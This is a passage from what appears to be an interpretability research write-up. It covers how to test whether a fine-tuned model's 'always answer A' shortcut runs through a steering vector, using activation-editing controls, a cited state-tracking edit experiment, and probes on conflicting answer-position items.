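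The test must also show that the fine-tuned model itself uses the vector. Adding the vector to the original model should reproduce the option-A rate, and removing its direction from the confounded arm should bring the rate back down. Random vectors of the same length should do neither. The vector also shouldn't be much larger than the change that fine-tuning made. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that two successful steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change they were supposed to imitate, and that they did almost nothing at natural size. A vector that makes a model answer A may therefore work differently from fine-tuning that produces the same answer.

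In another experiment, Shih and colleagues showed that a model used an edited value. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the current state in the activations without changing the text. One model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match. If the edit had only pushed the model towards a fixed answer, the result would not have changed with the move.

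For an always-A model, the equivalent test is to check whether the model selects the correct option internally before the shortcut changes the answer to A. A researcher could train a probe like Wong and colleagues' on the unconfounded arm and apply it to the confounded one, after checking that it still works there. Suppose 34 is at C and the model answers A. If the probe's reading is the third option, the shortcut probably acts when the model picks the letter. If the reading is the first option, the shortcut acts earlier, or the model no longer does the sum. But if 34 is at A, the probe gives the same reading whether or not the model solved the problem, so even this test needs conflict items.
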